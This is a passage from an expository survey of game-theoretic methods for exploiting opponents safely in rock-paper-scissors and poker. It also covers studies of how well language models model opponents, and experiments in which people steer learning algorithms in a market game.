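A simpler compromise is to toss a biased coin before each round and play either the best response or the equilibrium strategy. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) uses this as a baseline for better methods. In the half-rock example, a program that plays paper with probability *q* and otherwise chooses uniformly has an exploitability of *q* and gains *q*/4. The table compares the two approaches.

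| Permitted loss per round | Best mix (rock / paper / scissors) | Gain from best mix | Gain from coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33% / 43% / 23% | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| 1/3 | 33% / 67% / 0% | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| 2/3 | 17% / 83% / 0% | 0.208 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0% / 100% / 0% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

For limits up to 1/3, the coin toss gains half as much because it takes probability equally from rock and scissors. Keeping rock is useful because it beats the scissors that an opponent would use against paper.

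The limit also slows the program's losses if the opponent changes strategy. In the earlier example of an opponent who switches to scissors after 100 rounds, a program that always played paper would lose its 25 points of profit in 25 rounds. With a limit of 1/3, it would have made about 17 points and would take 50 rounds to lose them.

### A loss limit that changes during the match

McCracken and Bowling call a strategy ε-safe if it loses at most ε a round, on average, relative to the value of the game. A fixed ε allows too little risk when the opponent model predicts well and too much when it doesn't, so they adjust ε after every round. Their algorithm adds to ε the average score that the program's mix of moves would have earned against the opponent's actual move. It also adds an allowance that shrinks each round, which in rock-paper-scissors is 1 point for the first round, 1/2 for the second,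 1/3 for the third and so on.

In the first round, the limit is 1, so the program can play paper with certainty. If the opponent plays scissors, the program loses a point, and its limit for the second round is 1 − 1 + 1/2 = 1/2. It might then play paper 75% of the time and rock 25%. If the opponent plays rock, this mix scores 0.75 on average, and the limit rises to 1/2 + 3/4 + 1/3, or about 1.6, so the program can again play its best response.

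Whatever the opponent does, the program's average total loss can't exceed the sum of the allowances, which is about 7.5 points over 1,000 rounds. The loss per round shrinks toward zero as the match goes on.

McCracken and Bowling applied this limit to each of the 24 modelling programs in their rerun of the rock-paper-scissors competition, one at a time. Fifteen programs scored significantly more with it and none scored significantly less. The weakest, Peterbot, went from losing 19,674 points over its 24 matches to finishing 101 ahead. RussRocker4, a middling program, lost to Phasenbott, one of the strongest entrants, by 6 points instead of 530, and still beat the weak programs by as much as before. Iocaine Powder's score hardly changed, because it had few losses to prevent.

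They then repeated the experiment with Hedge, which switched between each program's recommended move and random play. Hedge also helped the weak programs, but it significantly lowered the scores of five stronger ones. Its guarantee allows a shortfall of up to 37 points in a match of this length, five times as much as the loss limit does. However, Hedge also guarantees that a program with a good model will score nearly as well as it would by always following that model. McCracken and Bowling have not proved this for their method, although in their tests it came closer to that score than Hedge did.

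### Gifts

Without the small allowances, a program using this method could never start exploiting an opponent at rock-paper-scissors. With a limit of zero, it must choose each move with equal probability, which averages zero against every move, so the limit never rises. For the same reason, the game has no gifts (opponent strategies that are not a best response to some equilibrium strategy). Any program must therefore risk some of its guaranteed average to profit from an opponent's habits in this game.

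An algorithm can exploit an opponent more safely by waiting for more evidence. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* (Wang, Boularias and colleagues) presents a method that keeps a set of strategies the opponent might be using, chosen so that it very probably includes the real one. The method has a high probability, but no guarantee, of doing at least as well as equilibrium play. Suppose an opponent has played 200 rocks, 100 papers and 100 scissors. The estimated profit from always playing paper is 0.25 a round, with a 95% range of about 0.17 to 0.33, so paper is very likely to be profitable. This assumes that the opponent will keep playing the same way.

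In poker, a program can sometimes exploit an opponent without risking anything of its own. Jeary and Turrini recount that Ganzfried and Sandholm conjectured in 2011 that this was impossible, then disproved the conjecture in 2015. Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms track how much the opponent has given away through mistakes. The program plays an equilibrium strategy until that total covers the most it could lose by trying to exploit the opponent for one hand.

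In Kuhn poker, for example, suppose the program plays first, using the equilibrium strategy described earlier, and the opponent calls a bet with a Jack and loses 2 chips. The program doesn't credit the full amount to the account, because most of it came from the luck of holding the King. It calculates what its strategy would earn on average against the most damaging opponent who makes that call. That average is +1/9 chip instead of −1/18, so the call adds 1/6 of a chip to the account. A second such call brings the total to 1/3.

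Now suppose this opponent usually folds Jacks and always folds Queens to a bet. As before, the program can gain 1/6 of a chip a hand by betting every Jack and passing at first with every King. If it also calls with only a third of its Queens after passing, instead of two thirds, its exploitability is 1/3 of a chip, so the account covers exactly one hand of this strategy.

If the opponent folds a Queen to a bet on that hand, the same calculation raises the account to 1/2, and the program can continue exploiting the opponent. After any other result, the account falls to zero and the program returns to equilibrium play. On average, it never risks more than the opponent has already given away, so it still earns at least the value of the game over the match.

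But the account grows slowly. An opponent who called every bet with a Jack would give away 1/6 of a chip a hand. The program would detect this only when it held the King and the opponent held the Jack, which happens in one deal out of six, so it would record an average of 1/36 of a chip a hand. This version of the method also requires access to the opponent's cards after every hand, which ordinary poker doesn't allow.

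Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms need an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody has for full-size no-limit poker. Jeary and Turrini adapt them to approximate equilibrium strategies by having the program guarantee at least the worst average result that its own starting strategy could have had, rather than the value of the game.

Under this lower standard, more of the opponent's choices count as gifts, even in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a program starts with the mix from the first row of the table, which can lose 0.1 a round. If the opponent plays rock, the mix scores 0.2, which is 0.3 better than its worst case. The program can add that 0.3 to its account because the opponent missed a chance to exploit it. But the program guarantees only that it won't lose more than 0.1 a round on average, and starting with a more exploitable mix would weaken that guarantee.

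### Restricted Nash response

A computer can easily find the best ε-safe strategy in rock-paper-scissors, but searching for it directly is infeasible even in moderately large games. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) shows how to find it by solving for an equilibrium, which poker programs could already do.

To compute a restricted Nash response, researchers assume that the opponent follows the model with probability *p* and otherwise plays freely. They represent this by adding a hidden chance event at the start of each hand. Milec and colleagues describe the result as two copies of the game, one where the opponent has to act as the model predicts and another where the opponent can do anything. Only the opponent knows which copy they are in, so the program needs one strategy that works for both. The restricted Nash response is the program's equilibrium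 strategy in this modified game.

At *p* = 0, the restricted Nash response is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and at *p* = 1 it is the best response to the model. In between, *p* can represent how much confidence to place in the model. Johanson and colleagues give the example of facing a new version of a familiar program and expecting it to play 75% of hands as the old version did. A designer can also use *p* simply to balance profit against risk, adjusting it until the exploitability is acceptable.

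The free opponent always chooses the most damaging reply, so the program's average payoff in the modified game is

$$v + p \times \text{gain} - (1-p) \times \text{exploitability},$$

where *v* is the value of the original game and the gain is what the strategy earns above *v* against the model. The restricted Nash response makes this total as large as possible. If some other strategy gained more against the model without being more exploitable, its total would be higher, which is a contradiction. So a restricted Nash response always gets the best possible gain for its level of exploitability, provided the model is right.

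Against the half-rock player, each point of exploitability up to 1/3 adds half a point of gain. This is worthwhile only if *p*/2 is greater than 1 − *p*, or *p* is above 2/3. Beyond 1/3, each point of exploitability adds only an eighth of a point, so *p* must be above 8/9. The restricted Nash response is therefore uniform play for *p* below 2/3, one third rock and two thirds paper for *p* between 2/3 and 8/9, and always paper above that. Larger games have many more decisions to adjust, so the strategy can change more gradually as *p* rises.

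Johanson and colleagues tested the method in heads-up limit hold'em against seven existing programs. They typically built each model from 5 million hands. For each opponent, they computed a best response to the model and a restricted Nash response with an exploitability of about 100 mbb/game, both in a simplified version of the game. They then played every response against all seven programs and an approximate equilibrium strategy. The table shows four of the seven, in mbb/game. "Others" is the average against the seven opponents that the response was not designed for.

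| Intended opponent | Equilibrium vs. intended | Best response vs. intended | Best response vs. others | Restricted vs. intended | Restricted vs. others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | −472 | 582 | 7 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | −318 | 293 | 11 |
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | −167 | 85 | 37 |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | −30 | 112 | 50 |

A60 is a very weak program. The best response to it won 2,170 mbb/game from it but lost to every other opponent. The restricted response won about a quarter as much from A60, which was six times what equilibrium play won, and roughly broke even against the others. The equilibrium strategy averaged between 51 and 59 mbb/game against the same groups of other opponents, so a restricted response designed for the wrong opponent does worse than equilibrium play but far better than a best response designed for the wrong opponent.

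The restricted responses were also less affected by small changes in the opponent. S1239 is nearly the same program as S1399. The best response to S1399 won 75 mbb/game from S1239, compared with 106 for the best response to S1239 itself. The restricted response to S1399 won 105, compared with 111 for the one designed for S1239. Restricted responses seem to rely more on weaknesses that the two programs share.

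In practice, a program rarely has a model of the specific opponent it faces. Johanson and colleagues therefore let a program choose among four prepared responses during 1,000-hand matches, and tested it against two programs it had no models of. It won more than equilibrium play did when the four were restricted responses, but did badly when they were best responses.

### Trusting the model only where there is data

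Five million hands are far more than any person will play against a program. To see what happens with less data, Johanson and Bowling modelled a program much like Orange, a slightly too aggressive player from a 2007 match between people and machines. In their simplified version of the game, a perfect opponent could win only 28 mbb/game from this program.

With fewer than 100,000 observed hands, raising *p* made the restricted Nash responses both more exploitable and less profitable. They did worse against Orange than an equilibrium strategy computed without the data. Even with a million hands, high values of *p* produced responses that did well against the model but markedly worse against Orange.

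The problem was using a single *p* for the whole model. A program observes an opponent's first decision in nearly every hand, but may observe a particular decision in the last betting round once or never. Where the model had no data, it assumed the opponent would call, and a high *p* made the response rely on that assumption as heavily as on a frequency estimated from thousands of observations.

Johanson and Bowling's data-biased response sets the probability that the opponent has to follow the model separately for each decision point. One version increases this probability in proportion to the number of observations, up to a maximum after ten. If the maximum is 0.9, the probability is 0.9 at a decision point the program has seen ten or more times, and 0.36 at one it has seen four times. At a decision point the program has never seen, the opponent is free to play anything, so the program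 prepares for the worst there.

This version did no worse against Orange as the maximum rose to 1, so it avoided the overfitting. A version that relied fully on the model after a single observation still overfitted, so the guesses about unseen decisions were not the only cause.

Data-biased responses also worked with more kinds of data, which matters because a program that learns about people has to use whatever hands they happen to play. Restricted Nash responses needed hands that Orange had played against Probe, a program that reaches unusual situations by never folding and by calling or raising at random. Hands that Orange had played against itself were useless for restricted Nash responses. Data-biased responses did better with the Probe hands but could benefit from either kind.

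The profits were small, though. The version with proportional trust never won more than 20 mbb/game from Orange, while its exploitability rose to about 200 at the highest settings. With only 100 or 1,000 hands, it hardly improved on equilibrium play, but it was only slightly more exploitable as long as the maximum stayed below 1. Using a few hundred hands against a person would therefore be fairly safe but might not gain much, unless the person made bigger mistakes than Orange.

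### Measuring exploitability before playing

The methods so far control risk through the way they construct a strategy. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, published in July 2026, Li and Huang add a direct check. Their program calculates the exploitability of each strategy before playing it, and rejects any that exceeds a fixed budget. Their main tests use Leduc hold'em with a budget of 0.15 chips a hand. In an 800-hand match, the program reconsiders its strategy six times, following these steps:

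1. It sorts the opponent's decisions into 12 groups, according to the strength of their hand and whether they are facing a raise. It then compares how often they take each action with how often an equilibrium player would. It treats a difference as real only if the whole range of plausible frequencies is more than 10 percentage points from equilibrium. Against an opponent who doesn't change strategy, the chance of even one false alarm in the match is at most about 5%.
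2. It builds a model that plays the equilibrium strategy except where it has found a real difference. There it assumes the smallest difference that fits the data. If an equilibrium player would raise 20% of the time and the plausible range for the opponent is 35% to 55%, the model raises 15 percentage points more often than equilibrium.
3. It computes a restricted response to the model for a particular *p*, applying *p* at each decision as in a data-biased response.
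4. It calculates how much a perfect opponent could win from the complete strategy in the original game. If the result is over budget, it tries a lower *p*. If it is within budget, it tries up to two higher values.
5. It plays the approved strategy without changes until the next check.

The fourth step doesn't use the model, so the limit holds even if the model is wrong or the opponent knows exactly what the program will do. The program can still lose, but its average result can't fall more than 0.15 chips a hand below the value of the game, apart from a small numerical error. In one test, an opponent showed a weakness and then switched to the best response once the program began exploiting it. The program lost 0.009 chips a hand over the match, compared with 1.25 for a version without the limit.

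Before testing the full method, Li and Huang measured how much restricted responses could earn with a perfect model of the opponent. Against a player who called far too often, *p* = 0.5 earned 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability. But against a player with milder faults, restricted responses gained almost nothing within the budget, so no single value of *p* suited every opponent.

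They then tested the full method against 24 scripted opponents and compared it with other rules. One of these, an all-or-nothing rule, plays the equilibrium strategy but tests a suspected weakness in about one hand in ten. It switches to a full best response only when the winnings from those tests are convincing. The table shows the average gain over equilibrium play, in chips per hand, in the last fifth of each match.

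| Rule | Average gain | Opponents exploited (of 24) | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response with perfect knowledge | 1.169 | 24 | 6.11 |
| All-or-nothing | 0.034 | 11 | not measured |
| Coin toss between best response to the model and equilibrium | 0.227 | 13 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response, *p* fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 | 0.143 |
| Certified method | 0.209 | 13 | 0.150 |

The certified method gained 6.2 times as much as the all-or-nothing rule, which kept paying for tests that never became convincing and lost money overall to three opponents. The coin toss gained slightly more than the certified method, but its exploitability at one point reached nearly 14 times the budget. As in rock-paper-scissors, mixing in a full best response is an inefficient way to take a small risk.

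Simply fixing *p* at 0.5 gained 92% as much and also stayed within the budget. A fixed *p* doesn't guarantee this, however, and in a smaller test, setting it to 0.7 exceeded the budget by 65%. So the main benefit of the check is that a designer doesn't have to guess a safe *p*.

Even the certified method earned only 18% of what perfect knowledge would have earned. Of the 24 opponents, 12 played an equilibrium strategy except for one or two blatant blunders. The other 12 deviated slightly from equilibrium in many situations, which probably makes them more like people, and they accounted for much of the shortfall. Li and Huang's program found enough evidence to exploit only two of them in 800 hands. With a statistical test better suited to long matches, it exploited one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. Detecting that an opponent takes some action 28% of the time instead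 of 10% required around 1,000 observations, but 800 hands supplied only 40 to 155 for each group of situations.

A program can also miss large mistakes if they are rare. In a version of Leduc hold'em with five ranks of cards instead of three, Li and Huang created three opponents that blundered only in a situation that seldom arose. The best counter-strategy could have won at least 1.3 chips a hand from each, but the program gained nothing in 800 hands.

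The method gave similar results in a small version of Liar's Dice, a bluffing game in which players bid on hidden dice, gaining 5.8 times as much as the all-or-nothing rule. Li and Huang also tried it in this game against 12 opponents they hadn't scripted, which were equilibrium-finding programs stopped at various points in training. It did better than equilibrium play against 11 of them, but by an average of only 0.0065 chips a hand. Li and Huang didn't test the method against people.

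### Larger games

In Leduc hold'em, checking a strategy takes about three milliseconds and computing one takes about seven seconds. In full-size no-limit poker, an exact check is infeasible, and a program can't solve the whole game again whenever its model changes. Li and Huang say the main direction for future work is to develop approximate checks that still give a valid limit.

Sampling reduces the computation needed to find a restricted Nash response. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (2014) uses sampling in the same way as Monte Carlo CFR. This helps a program prepare responses before a match, but not necessarily adapt during it.

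A program can use a model of its opponent while solving only the part of the hand it is in. DeepStack also solved hands this way, but without a model. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) shows that earlier methods of limiting risk stop working when a program looks only partway ahead, and it proposes a replacement. The resulting program can respond immediately to an opponent strategy it hasn't seen before, but it needs a model of the opponent to start with. It outperformed the best previous methods against Slumbot.

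*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) argues that the usual standard of safety, which compares a program with a perfect equilibrium player, is too strict for large games. It proposes instead that trying to exploit an opponent should not make a program more exploitable. Jeary and Turrini's guarantee similarly compares a program with its own starting strategy. The 2024 paper's method, OX-Search, applies the new standard while solving parts of a hand during play, and has a proof that covers inaccurate models of the opponent. In tests on poker games, it was more profitable and less exploitable than earlier methods.

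With more than two players, a program has no value of the game to protect. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) suggests assuming that each opponent follows a model with some probability and otherwise plays a best response. The program can set this probability separately for each opponent, so it can rely much more on its model of a familiar player than on its model of a stranger.

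## Language models as predictors of their opponents

The programs described so far use predictors that people designed or trained for a particular game, such as tables of counts for rock-paper-scissors or AlphaExploitem's network for reading past poker hands. A general language model can predict an opponent without game-specific design or training. It has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage. If the passage is the record of a match, the model has to pick up regularities in both players' moves to continue it well. Like AlphaExploitem, it adapts during a match only by reading the record as it grows.

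Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues compared language models with people at rock-paper-scissors, using a simple prompt. It contains the rules, the length of the match (300 rounds), and both players' choices and the result for every earlier round. It ends with an instruction to consider the opponent's strategy and answer with a move. Each round is a separate query, so the model's only memory of the match is the record of earlier rounds, which is 299 rounds long by the end. The prompt contains no hints about which patterns to look for. A model that reasons before answering can come up with explanations for the opponent's moves and check them against the record, though it may miscount.

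Researchers can also ask a model directly for its prediction. One prompt in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) includes the record of a 27-round game and asks for the other player's most likely probabilities.

### People and models against the same bots

Wang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and the open-source GPT OSS 120B in late 2025. Each model played 20 games of 300 rounds against each of the 15 bots that Brockbank and Vul's students had faced.

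Both Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did against the seven bots with fixed patterns. The improvement was clearest against the two bots that reacted to the last result. People had beaten those two only slightly more often than chance. No model did noticeably better than chance against the bot with nine rules.

The three stronger models also found the patterns sooner than people did. Late in the match, the models and people had similar win rates, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that people eventually learn to exploit the patterns too. That probably applies mainly to the simple bots, because in the last 100 rounds people still had trouble with the two bots that reacted to results.

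GPT OSS 120B won less often as the match went on, although it had more data. The researchers suspect that it couldn't interpret long records of play. After each round, a Markov model only has to add one to a count, but a language model has to find the pattern again in a longer text.

All the players generally won less often against the eight adaptive bots. The three stronger models outperformed people against every one. Against the two most difficult bots, people and GPT OSS 120B won less than a third of the rounds, while the stronger models won slightly more than a third. These models avoided being exploited but did little exploiting themselves, even though a player who kept the same counts as the bot could have predicted most of its moves.

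The models received a complete record of earlier results before every move, while people saw each result as it happened and had to remember it. Part of the models' advantage may therefore come from not having to remember earlier results.

Earlier models did much worse. Wang and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Fan and others in which GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did no better than random play in ten-round matches against bots. GPT-4 could do some basic opponent modelling but was still worse than people.

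A year later, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, against the two algorithms that Zhang and colleagues had used with people. On average, the models finished 4.5 wins ahead of the algorithm that tended to stay after winning, but 6.4 wins behind the one that tended to stay after losing, which people had found easier to beat. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, lost to the second algorithm by an average of 20 wins, although random play would have broken even.

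### Programs that imitate the players

To investigate why the newer models did better than people, Wang and colleagues looked for short computer programs that made the same choices as each player. They used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their scores. The search started with a program that gave each move a probability of one third. At each step, Gemini 2.5 Flash received an earlier program, some other examples and their scores, and proposed changes. AlphaEvolve then adjusted the new program's numerical settings to fit the data and scored it on how well it predicted choices in games it had not been fitted to and how simple its code was.

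For each player, the researchers chose the simplest program that predicted nearly as well as the best one. The program for Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an average probability of about 0.49 to the move the model actually made, compared with 0.33 for uniform guessing. AlphaEvolve's best programs predicted moves better than a standard formula from behavioural economics and at least as well as a neural network, which is much harder to interpret.

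All the chosen programs have two main parts. One predicts the opponent's next move from the opponent's earlier moves. The other estimates the value of each of the player's moves, usually separately for each combination of the two players' last moves.

| Player | What the program tracks about the opponent | Estimates of its own moves' value | Learns about moves it didn't play |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | how often they play each move (3 numbers) | separate for each combination of last moves (27 numbers) | no |
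| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | what they play after each move (9 numbers) | separate for each combination (27 numbers) | yes |
| GPT 5.1 | what they play after each pair of moves (27 numbers) | separate for each combination (27 numbers) | yes |
| GPT OSS 120B | how often they play each move (3 numbers) | one for each move (3 numbers) | yes |

Wang and colleagues suggest that the stronger language models won more because they modeled the opponent in more detail. For example, a table of what follows each move can detect a bot that always upgrades, which a simple tally would miss.

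But this doesn't explain the improvement against the two bots that reacted to results, because their next move depends on both players' last moves and the larger tables include only the opponent's. What the programs learn from each round, shown in the table's last column, may matter more here. The programs for the language models calculate what all three moves would have earned, much as in regret matching, while the program for people learns only about the move played. The stronger models' programs can therefore fill in their 27 value estimates faster. GPT OSS 120B's program also learns about all three moves, but it has no separate estimates for different situations.

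None of the programs accounts for an opponent who is also predicting the player. Wang and colleagues call this level-1 reasoning, which is level 0 in the numbering used earlier for Iocaine Powder's variants. This limitation is consistent with the stronger models' narrow success against the hardest adaptive bots, since exploiting a bot that predicts its opponent takes a further step of reasoning.

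The researchers present the programs as hypotheses about behaviour, not as descriptions of what happens inside a person or a language model. The programs for the three stronger models predicted all three models' choices almost equally well, so there is little reason to conclude that GPT 5.1 tracked more than the Gemini models did. The program for people describes an average, and some individuals may well have tracked more than move frequencies.

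### When the opponent is predicting too

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and language models play 40-round blocks of rock-paper-scissors against algorithms with reasoning levels of 0, 1 and 2. The people believed they were playing another person. For the language models, the researchers replaced the names of the moves with the letters J, Q and Z, because models tend to favour particular moves in the ordinary game.

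GPT-5 scored higher than people at every level. Its average score rose by about 0.06 points a round with each extra level, while people's fell by 0.03 and DeepSeek's by 0.23. Asking DeepSeek to predict the opponent's move before choosing its own made the decline less steep but didn't significantly change its overall score.

GPT-5's advantage didn't extend to the study's other game, in which an employee decides whether to work and an employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-5 and people earned about the same against a level-2 employer.

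Sohail and colleagues fitted several existing models of strategic play to the rock-paper-scissors choices. The model that best fit GPT-5 assumes that a player reasons about the opponent's reasoning, which none of the programs AlphaEvolve produced for other language models do. In another analysis, GPT-5 tended to act one level above its opponent at all three levels, while people clearly did so only against level 0. But this analysis left out the 45% of rounds in which neither people's nor language models' choices pointed clearly to one level. Players who adapted correctly more often also did not score significantly higher.

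A simple habit can produce the same choices as reasoning about an opponent, so Xie, Zhao and Wilson (*Beyond Successful Play*, 2026) asked GPT-5.4 directly what its opponents expected. The opponents were simulated hide-and-seek players like those of Devaine and colleagues. These players calculate explicit probabilities, which the researchers could compare with GPT-5.4's answers.

GPT-5.4 received the record of a match and estimated the probability its opponent had assigned to it choosing each side. Its estimates were typically off by about 16 percentage points, while answering 50% every time would have been off by about 11. In a separate test with 54 decisions, it chose the better side 67% of the time using its own estimates and 96% of the time when the researchers supplied the opponent's actual expectations.

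GPT-5.4 could use a correct belief about its opponent much more reliably than it could form one. Cross and colleagues found a similar gap in GPT-4o, which could use the right description of a bot but often failed to produce it. A player in hide-and-seek can still do well with poor estimates, because only two replies are possible. If the opponent has a 90% chance of choosing left, an estimate of 55% leads to the same reply as an estimate of 90%.

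Making a model state its prediction doesn't always improve its play. Xie and colleagues compared prompting models for a move alone with prompting them for the opponent's strategy and next move as well. Against a level-2 opponent, GPT-5.4 scored about 9 more points over 50 rounds as the hider when it also gave the predictions, but there was no clear difference as the seeker. Qwen2.5-32B, an older model, scored about 27 to 32 fewer points when it gave them against an opponent who followed win-stay/lose-shift.

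Developers have since released stronger models than GPT-5.4, but there appear to be no comparable published results for them.

### Playing poker well

Provost and colleagues had each language model play 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, the near-equilibrium program. *PokerSkill* used the same opponent to test whether expert advice would help. Its ordinary code identifies the type of hand, the shared cards and the betting so far, then selects relevant advice from a library written by experienced players. The code also narrows the choice to a few reasonable actions, and the language model makes the final decision.

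The table combines results from both papers.

| Player | Average loss to GTO Wizard AI (mbb/game) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1,362 |
| Always folding | 646 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 204 |
| Slumbot | 194 |
| GPT-5.4 | 178 |
| GPT-5.3 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | 132 |
| Expert rules without a language model | 132 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with expert advice | 80 |
| GPT-5.5 with expert advice | 57 |

Language models improved greatly in less than three years. GPT-4 lost twice as much as a player who always folded, while GPT-5.3 lost about an eighth as much as GPT-4. The expert rules alone did about as well as GPT-5.5 alone, but the two together did much better than either. The rules-only version always took the first action the rules allowed, so GPT-5.5 must have been choosing well among the allowed actions.

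Some of the losses came from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 got its own cards wrong in about 2% of hands, usually by confusing two cards of the same suit with two of different suits. Claude Opus 4.6 once had a strong hand with a seven and a four, but reasoned as if it held a king and a queen and had made nothing.

The models were also predictable. When the opponent opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 raised again only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent could have folded almost all weaker hands in response. Provost and colleagues found that the models tended to look for the best action with the cards they held, without considering how they would play their other possible hands. Training on more writing about poker may not fix this. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) describes a pilot study in which a model trained on discussions from a poker forum still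 reasoned about one hand at a time.

The matches against GTO Wizard AI don't show how much an adaptive player could win from these habits.

### Adapting to a particular poker opponent

The matches also don't test whether the models can adapt. In the *PokerSkill* experiment, the conversation with the language model covered only the current hand, so the model couldn't use anything the opponent had done in previous hands. Even with a full record, it would have found few habits to exploit, because the opponent played close to equilibrium.

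Older models have beaten some weaker programs. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o finished ahead of two programs that don't play an equilibrium strategy and behind a third. The paper cites this as evidence that large models can exploit such opponents. But a program can beat opponents who make outright mistakes just by playing soundly, as Cepheus did against visitors to its website.

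A better test would compare the same model with and without access to earlier hands, as Murgoci and colleagues did with AlphaExploitem. No published test appears to do this for a general language model in full-size poker.

Public tournaments between language models don't settle the question either. OpenAI's o3 won a five-day contest among nine models in 2025, and TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* attributes the win to its consistent play. The contest lasted 3,799 hands, according to tbreak's *openai o3 wins ai poker tournament*. If results varied as much as Pluribus's did before the correction for luck, each model's average would have a standard error of about 120 mbb/game, more than twice what a professional hopes to win from a weaker player.

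In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) announced a heads-up tournament organized by Google DeepMind and Kaggle and wrote that models must adapt to their opponents' playing styles to do well. A longer tournament could rank the models more reliably, but a ranking alone wouldn't show whether the winner had adapted or just made fewer mistakes.

### The missing matches against people

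In the experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Sohail and colleagues, people and language models played the same bots but never each other. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Akata and others that did pair models with people in repeated games, but it was about cooperation and coordination, where a player can gain by being predictable. No published experiment appears to have had a current language model play people at rock-paper-scissors, matching pennies or full-size poker long enough to measure its advantage.

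Success against the bots is weak evidence of how a match against people would go, because people follow patterns much less consistently. The fixed-pattern bots followed their rules 90% of the time, so a player who knew the rule could gain 0.85 points a round. The five-model program gained only about 0.12 points a round from students, which is what a player would earn by always countering a move that had a 41% chance of coming next.

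A 90% habit stands out after a few repetitions. A 41% habit takes about 140 rounds to differ from one third by twice the standard deviation expected from chance, even if the player already knows which habit to look for. The opponent may also have changed habits by then. Finding such a weak pattern requires accurate counting over a long record. This is easy for a Markov model, but these experiments didn't test it in language models.

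A language model would also have habits of its own. When Zheng and colleagues had their six models play each other, the last result detectably influenced the next choice in 63 of 126 cases. The same was true of 36 of the 90 people tested by Zhang and colleagues. Newer models may be less predictable, but AlphaEvolve's success in predicting Gemini 2.5 Flash suggests they still have patterns. Some of these patterns may simply be good replies to a predictable bot.

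## Steering an opponent who learns

The programs described so far look for habits that an opponent already has. A player who understands how the opponent learns can also create habits, by choosing moves for their effect on the opponent's later play. This often means passing up the best response now to earn more later. People have steered learning algorithms this way, and algorithms have steered people, though mostly in games and tasks that aren't zero-sum.

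### Leading an algorithm in a market

In *Rage Against the Machines*, Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008) had people play a market game against five learning algorithms. The person and the computer each ran a firm selling the same product. In each of 40 rounds, each chose how many units to make without seeing the other's choice. The price was 109 minus the total units made, and each unit cost 1 to make. If Alice makes *a* units and the computer makes *c*, her profit is (108 − *a* − *c*) × *a*, unless the price falls to zero.

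In equilibrium, each firm makes 36 units and earns 1,296. One of the algorithms always played the best response to the person's last quantity *a*, which is to make (108 − *a*)/2 units. If Alice predicted the computer's quantity perfectly every round and played the best response, both firms would settle at 36 units. She can earn more by making 54 units every round. The computer then makes 27, so she earns 1,458 and it earns 729. In any one of these rounds she could earn 1,640 by making only 40 units, but the computer would make more in the next round.

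One person found an even more profitable method, a four-round cycle. The table leaves out the small random variations that the researchers added to the computer's choices.

| Person makes | Computer makes | Person's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 108 | 33 | −108 |
| 70 | 0 | 2,660 |
| 54 | 19 | 1,890 |
| 42 | 27 | 1,638 |

Producing 108 units drives the price to zero, so the computer produces nothing in the next round. The person then profits for three rounds while the computer recovers. The cycle earns an average of 1,520 a round, 2 less than the best possible cycle. This person played the same algorithm three times and left the researchers two comments, "tried to trick him" and "tricked him".

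Of the 681 participants, 631 played online for a place on a high-score list and 50 played in a laboratory for money. They knew their opponent was a computer program, but not how it worked. On average they made 48 units a round to the computers' 34, and they earned more than four of the five algorithms. But first-time players averaged slightly less than the equilibrium profit, even against the algorithms that were easier to lead.

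Dürsch and colleagues also simulated a player who knew exactly what the computer was about to do and played the best response, but ignored the effect on later rounds. People who came back to play again earned more than this simulated player against three of the algorithms. For them, influencing the computer was worth more than perfect prediction would have been. (These people had practice, and online they could choose to face the same algorithm again.)

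The algorithms differed in how easily people could lead them:

- **Best response** reacted only to the last round, so people gained an advantage almost at once.
- **Trial and error** kept changing its quantity in the same direction while its profits rose, and reversed when they fell. Experienced players also did well against it by making large quantities.
- **Reinforcement learning** favoured quantities that had earned it more in the past. Nine of the ten highest scorers played against it, but they needed luck. The top scorer faced a copy that got stuck at around 10 units.
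- **Fictitious play** responded to the person's whole history, so people had to make large quantities for many rounds before it gave way. It earned more than the other algorithms.
- **Imitation** copied whichever firm had earned more in the last round. It was the only algorithm that people didn't exploit.

The imitating program was hard to exploit because the firm that makes more units earns more whenever the price is above the cost. If Alice makes 54 units, the program soon makes 54 too, and neither firm earns anything. The program did slightly better than its human opponents, but both did badly.

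Three of the same researchers later proved in *Unbeatable imitation* (2012) that a player can profit from an imitator indefinitely only if the differences between the players' payoffs form a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors. In that game, Alice can beat an imitator every round. If she beats its rock with paper, it copies her paper, so she plays scissors. It then copies her scissors, so she plays rock, and the cycle repeats.

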